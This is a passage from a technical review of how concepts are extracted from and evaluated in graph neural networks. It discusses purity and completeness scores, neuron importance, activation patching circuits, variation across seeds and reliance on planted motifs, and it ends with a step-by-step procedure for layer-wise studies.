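|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 5$ | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| $k = 10$ | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| $k = 15$ | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

They conclude that a radius of two steps works best and that three steps bring in irrelevant parts of the base graph. Yet the best score, a perfect one, is for 15 clusters and three steps, probably because they skip drawings with more than 15 nodes. At three steps, most drawings that reach the base graph exceed this limit, so the score may describe only a few small examples. On BA-Grid, several layers have no purity score because their drawings were too large.

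Skipping large drawings affects some concepts more than others. A base node with 40 neighbours has 41 nodes in its one-step drawing, so it doesn't count towards purity at any radius above zero. The drawing of the inner tree node above would count in layers 1 and 2 but not in layer 3. An average over layers or methods therefore combines scores for different sets of concepts. Reporting how many clusters and drawings each score includes would reveal this, as would reporting the purity of randomly formed clusters under the same limits.

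Edit distance can also be misleading for drawings within its size limit. Jürß and colleagues point out that two chemical groups with very different effects may be only one edit apart, while drawings of the same group may differ by many edits because their irrelevant surroundings differ. Their alternative measure, conformity, needs no size limit, but it also took too much computation for GCExplainer's concepts on Reddit-Binary.

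### Agreement with the network

Completeness measures the decision tree's agreement with the true labels, not with the network. On Reddit-Binary, a tree that reproduced the network's answers perfectly would have scored 0.899, the network's accuracy, but GCExplainer's completeness is 0.967. If both scores came from the same threads, the tree and the network disagreed on between 6.8 and 13.4 percent of them.

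The two scores may count different things. According to Jürß and colleagues, GCExplainer's completeness for graph classification is calculated by predicting the graph's label from one node at a time and averaging over nodes. The network instead makes one prediction per thread.

A GCN's completeness can exceed its accuracy. Magister and Liò report completeness of 91.4 percent and accuracy of 87.6 percent on Grid, and 79.6 and 73.0 percent on Reddit-Binary. These results contradict their statement that accuracy sets an upper limit on completeness. Falling accuracy in a deep network therefore doesn't by itself explain falling completeness.

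A simple remedy is to train a second decision tree to match the network's predictions and report both scores. Even if this tree closely matched the network, the network might not be using the concepts, since two classifiers can reach the same predictions in different ways. A stronger test, which would also work for HELP, is to replace every node's embedding with its cluster's average and check whether the network's predictions stay the same.

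### Importance, redundancy and erasure

A network can encode a concept without relying on it, as Xuanyuan and colleagues showed in their analysis of neurons. *Probing Graph Representations* cites similar cases in language, where models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

Erasure tests a neuron's importance by setting it to zero and measuring how much the prediction changes. Xuanyuan and colleagues found that this works poorly on graph networks because many neurons are redundant. Suppose three neurons detect NO₂ and any one of them is enough for the network to predict "mutagenic". Erasing one at a time doesn't change the prediction, so all three appear unimportant, even though erasing them together would remove it.

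They therefore measure importance from the weights that connect the last layer's neurons to the class scores:

$$\text{importance}(k) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \mathrm{Var}\big(w_k^1 n_G^k,\ \dots,\ w_k^r n_G^k\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of graphs, $n_G^k$ is the pooled value of neuron $k$ for graph $G$, and $w_k^j$ is its weight for class $j$. A neuron that adds 20 to one class's score and 18 to the other's has a variance of 1. A neuron that adds 5 to one and subtracts 5 from the other has a variance of 25, so it counts as more important although its contributions are smaller. This matters on IMDB-Binary, where some neurons that detect well-connected nodes raise the scores of both film genres and hardly help to choose between them.

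A second measure, correctness, is the absolute correlation between a neuron's pooled value and the network's loss. A neuron that is most active when the network is wrong can therefore score as high as one that is most active when the network is right.

Importance and correctness are not enough to establish how an intermediate layer's concepts affect the network's output. Importance is calculated from a neuron's direct weights to the classes, which only the last layer has, and correctness is only a correlation. Testing the effect of a concept in an earlier layer requires changing the concept and running the rest of the network.

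### Changing a layer and watching the output

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input. As *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it, one runs the network on a base input, stops at layer $l$, inserts the activations that a source input produced there and lets the later layers continue:

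$$y_{\text{patched}} = f_{>l}\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The change in the output shows the effect of whatever differs between the two sets of activations.

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) adapted a faster approximation of this technique to graph networks. Their first network had two layers and learned to compute shortest distances from a starting node, like two steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm. For each graph, they made a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges, but with the starting features reversed and the edge weights set to zero. They scored each connection between neurons by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the loss, then averaged the scores over nodes and graphs. Finally, they assembled a circuit from complete paths through the highest-scoring connections.

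The circuit had 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. On its own, it had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without it, the loss rose to about 21,871. The circuit was therefore sufficient and necessary for the network's performance, which no clustering or probe can show. He and colleagues had trained the network with a penalty on large weights, which helps produce such small circuits. The full network performed well after about 1,000 epochs, but the working circuit was larger than these ten connections until about 3,000 epochs, when they first performed well alone.

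A second network learned to compute distances from a starting node and to predict which nodes can be reached from it. It predicted reachability perfectly on a large test set of unfamiliar graphs, so a probe for "reachable" would presumably have succeeded too. But the circuit for reachability was almost identical to the one for distances. The network multiplied its internal distance value by −0.2927, added 2.6463 and predicted "reachable" if the result was positive, which means a distance value below about 9. It had learned a threshold on distance instead of a separate concept of reachability, and the test set didn't reveal this.

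He and colleagues also studied a larger network trained on seven algorithms, with 99,712 connections. They combined necessity and sufficiency in one score, although their printed formulas have the comparison reversed and would give a perfect circuit a score of 0. With the sign corrected, let $N$ be the share of predictions that change when one removes the circuit, and $S$ the share that stay the same when only the circuit remains. The score is

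$$\frac{2NS}{N + S}$$

For $N = 0.9$ and $S = 0.6$, this gives 0.72. A circuit scores high only if both values are high. The score does not penalise keeping the entire network, so one also has to report the circuit's size.

These circuits are weights in networks that imitate known algorithms, not concepts such as "bottom of a house". BA-Shapes has no node features to corrupt, but one could exchange embeddings between nodes instead. For example, replacing a top node's layer-2 embedding with a bottom node's should change what layer 3 computes if the network uses that distinction. As a control, one could replace it with the embedding of another house's top node. If both exchanges have the same effect, the network is responding to something other than the node's role.

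Message passing makes such tests harder to interpret than in other networks. Neighbouring nodes may hold copies of the same information, though intervening on all relevant nodes at once deals with this. The next layer also uses the edges again, so it may restore a distinction that the intervention removed. An intervention can also disrupt predictions just by producing embeddings unlike any the network has seen, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size. If two concepts share a direction, removing it affects both, even in a well-controlled test.

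### Differences between runs

Retraining a network with another seed can change its concepts, and reclustering the same embeddings can change the clusters. A difference between layers is meaningful only if it is larger than these variations. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings* (2022) found that results from linear probes varied by about 2 percent with the data split but by less than 0.01 percent with the probe's seed. Repeating only the probe would therefore make the results look more precise than they are.

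Magister and colleagues noticed that completeness on Reddit-Binary varied even when $k$ stayed the same:

| Clusters | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 20$ | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| $k = 30$ | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| $k = 40$ | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.940 |

The radius $n$ affects only the drawings, so it can't cause the variation in scores, which the paper attributes to k-means. But random variation wouldn't produce nearly the same three scores for each $k$. Average purity at $n = 1$ is also 2.056 in all three cases. Perhaps the number of clusters didn't change between these runs. If so, the results don't support the paper's conclusion that 20 clusters are enough for this dataset.

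Magister and Liò trained each network with five seeds and reported confidence intervals. On Tree-Cycles, the GCN's completeness averaged 77.5 percent, with an interval from 57.5 to 97.5. A ten-point difference between two layers of one such network could easily disappear if the network were retrained. The intervals for the CGC and pure CGC overlap, so the results on this dataset give little reason to prefer either.

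Runs with similar scores can still find different concepts. One run might group bottom nodes by the position of the attaching edge and another by the base node's number of neighbours, with the same completeness. A transition table between two runs at the same layer can show whether their concepts differ. If both splitting and merging are low, the runs found nearly the same groups. Sparse autoencoders need a similar check because their features also varied with the seed.

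### Relying on planted motifs

A network may not need the motif that a dataset's designers planted. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested this with a three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes. They gave the network only part of a node's surroundings and measured the entropy of its prediction, where lower values mean greater certainty:

| Input | Top node | Middle node | Bottom node |
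|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Entire receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the network was hardly more certain when given the whole house than when given the node alone. For one type of middle node, the triangle or the square usually led to the correct prediction, as the full house did. A concept that shows only a square may therefore describe the network correctly, even though it matches the planted motif less well. However, cutting a motif out of the graph changes how many neighbours its nodes have, which weakens the test.

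Researchers who know the motif can also choose settings to fit it. They often limit explanations on BA-Shapes to six edges because a house has six edges. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that this gives the method part of the answer. With this limit, 66 percent of GNNExplainer's subgraphs for top nodes led the network to a different prediction from the one they were supposed to explain. Magister and colleagues likewise chose their drawing radius to fit the house. Their results show what a user who knows the pattern's size can find, and may overstate what the method would find in unfamiliar data.

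A network may have no concept for some planted motifs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises an argument by Faber and colleagues about tasks in which one motif marks class 0 and another marks class 1. A network can predict class 0 by default and detect only the second motif, in which case a method that finds no concept for the first motif is right. Faber and colleagues also warn that trivial explanations, such as a node's nearest neighbours, can match a planted motif without reflecting the network's reasoning.

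Changing the dataset can rule out particular shortcuts. For example, counting neighbours is enough to classify most nodes in Tree-Cycles, but one could also attach six-node chains to the tree and label them "not ring". If a concept from the original dataset then covered both rings and chains, "ring" would be the wrong name for it.

### A procedure for a layer-wise study

1. Choose the range of $k$, the drawing radius and any list of properties on one set of graphs, and report results on another.
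2. Train at least five networks with different seeds and data splits, and keep an untrained copy of each.
3. Extract concepts from every layer of the trained and untrained networks, at several values of $k$.
4. Report completeness beside the majority class, the input features and, for whole graphs, the number of nodes. Measure agreement with the network's own answers separately.
5. Count how nodes split and merge between layers, and make the same table between seeds.
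6. Draw randomly chosen members of each concept at the same radius for all layers, and state how many drawings the purity score leaves out.
7. Exchange or remove concepts at all relevant nodes, erase redundant neurons together, and compare the effects with random changes of the same size. Without this step, the study can show what a layer encodes but not what later layers use.
8. Repeat the analysis on a version of the data that removes the easiest shortcut, and on at least one dataset without planted motifs.
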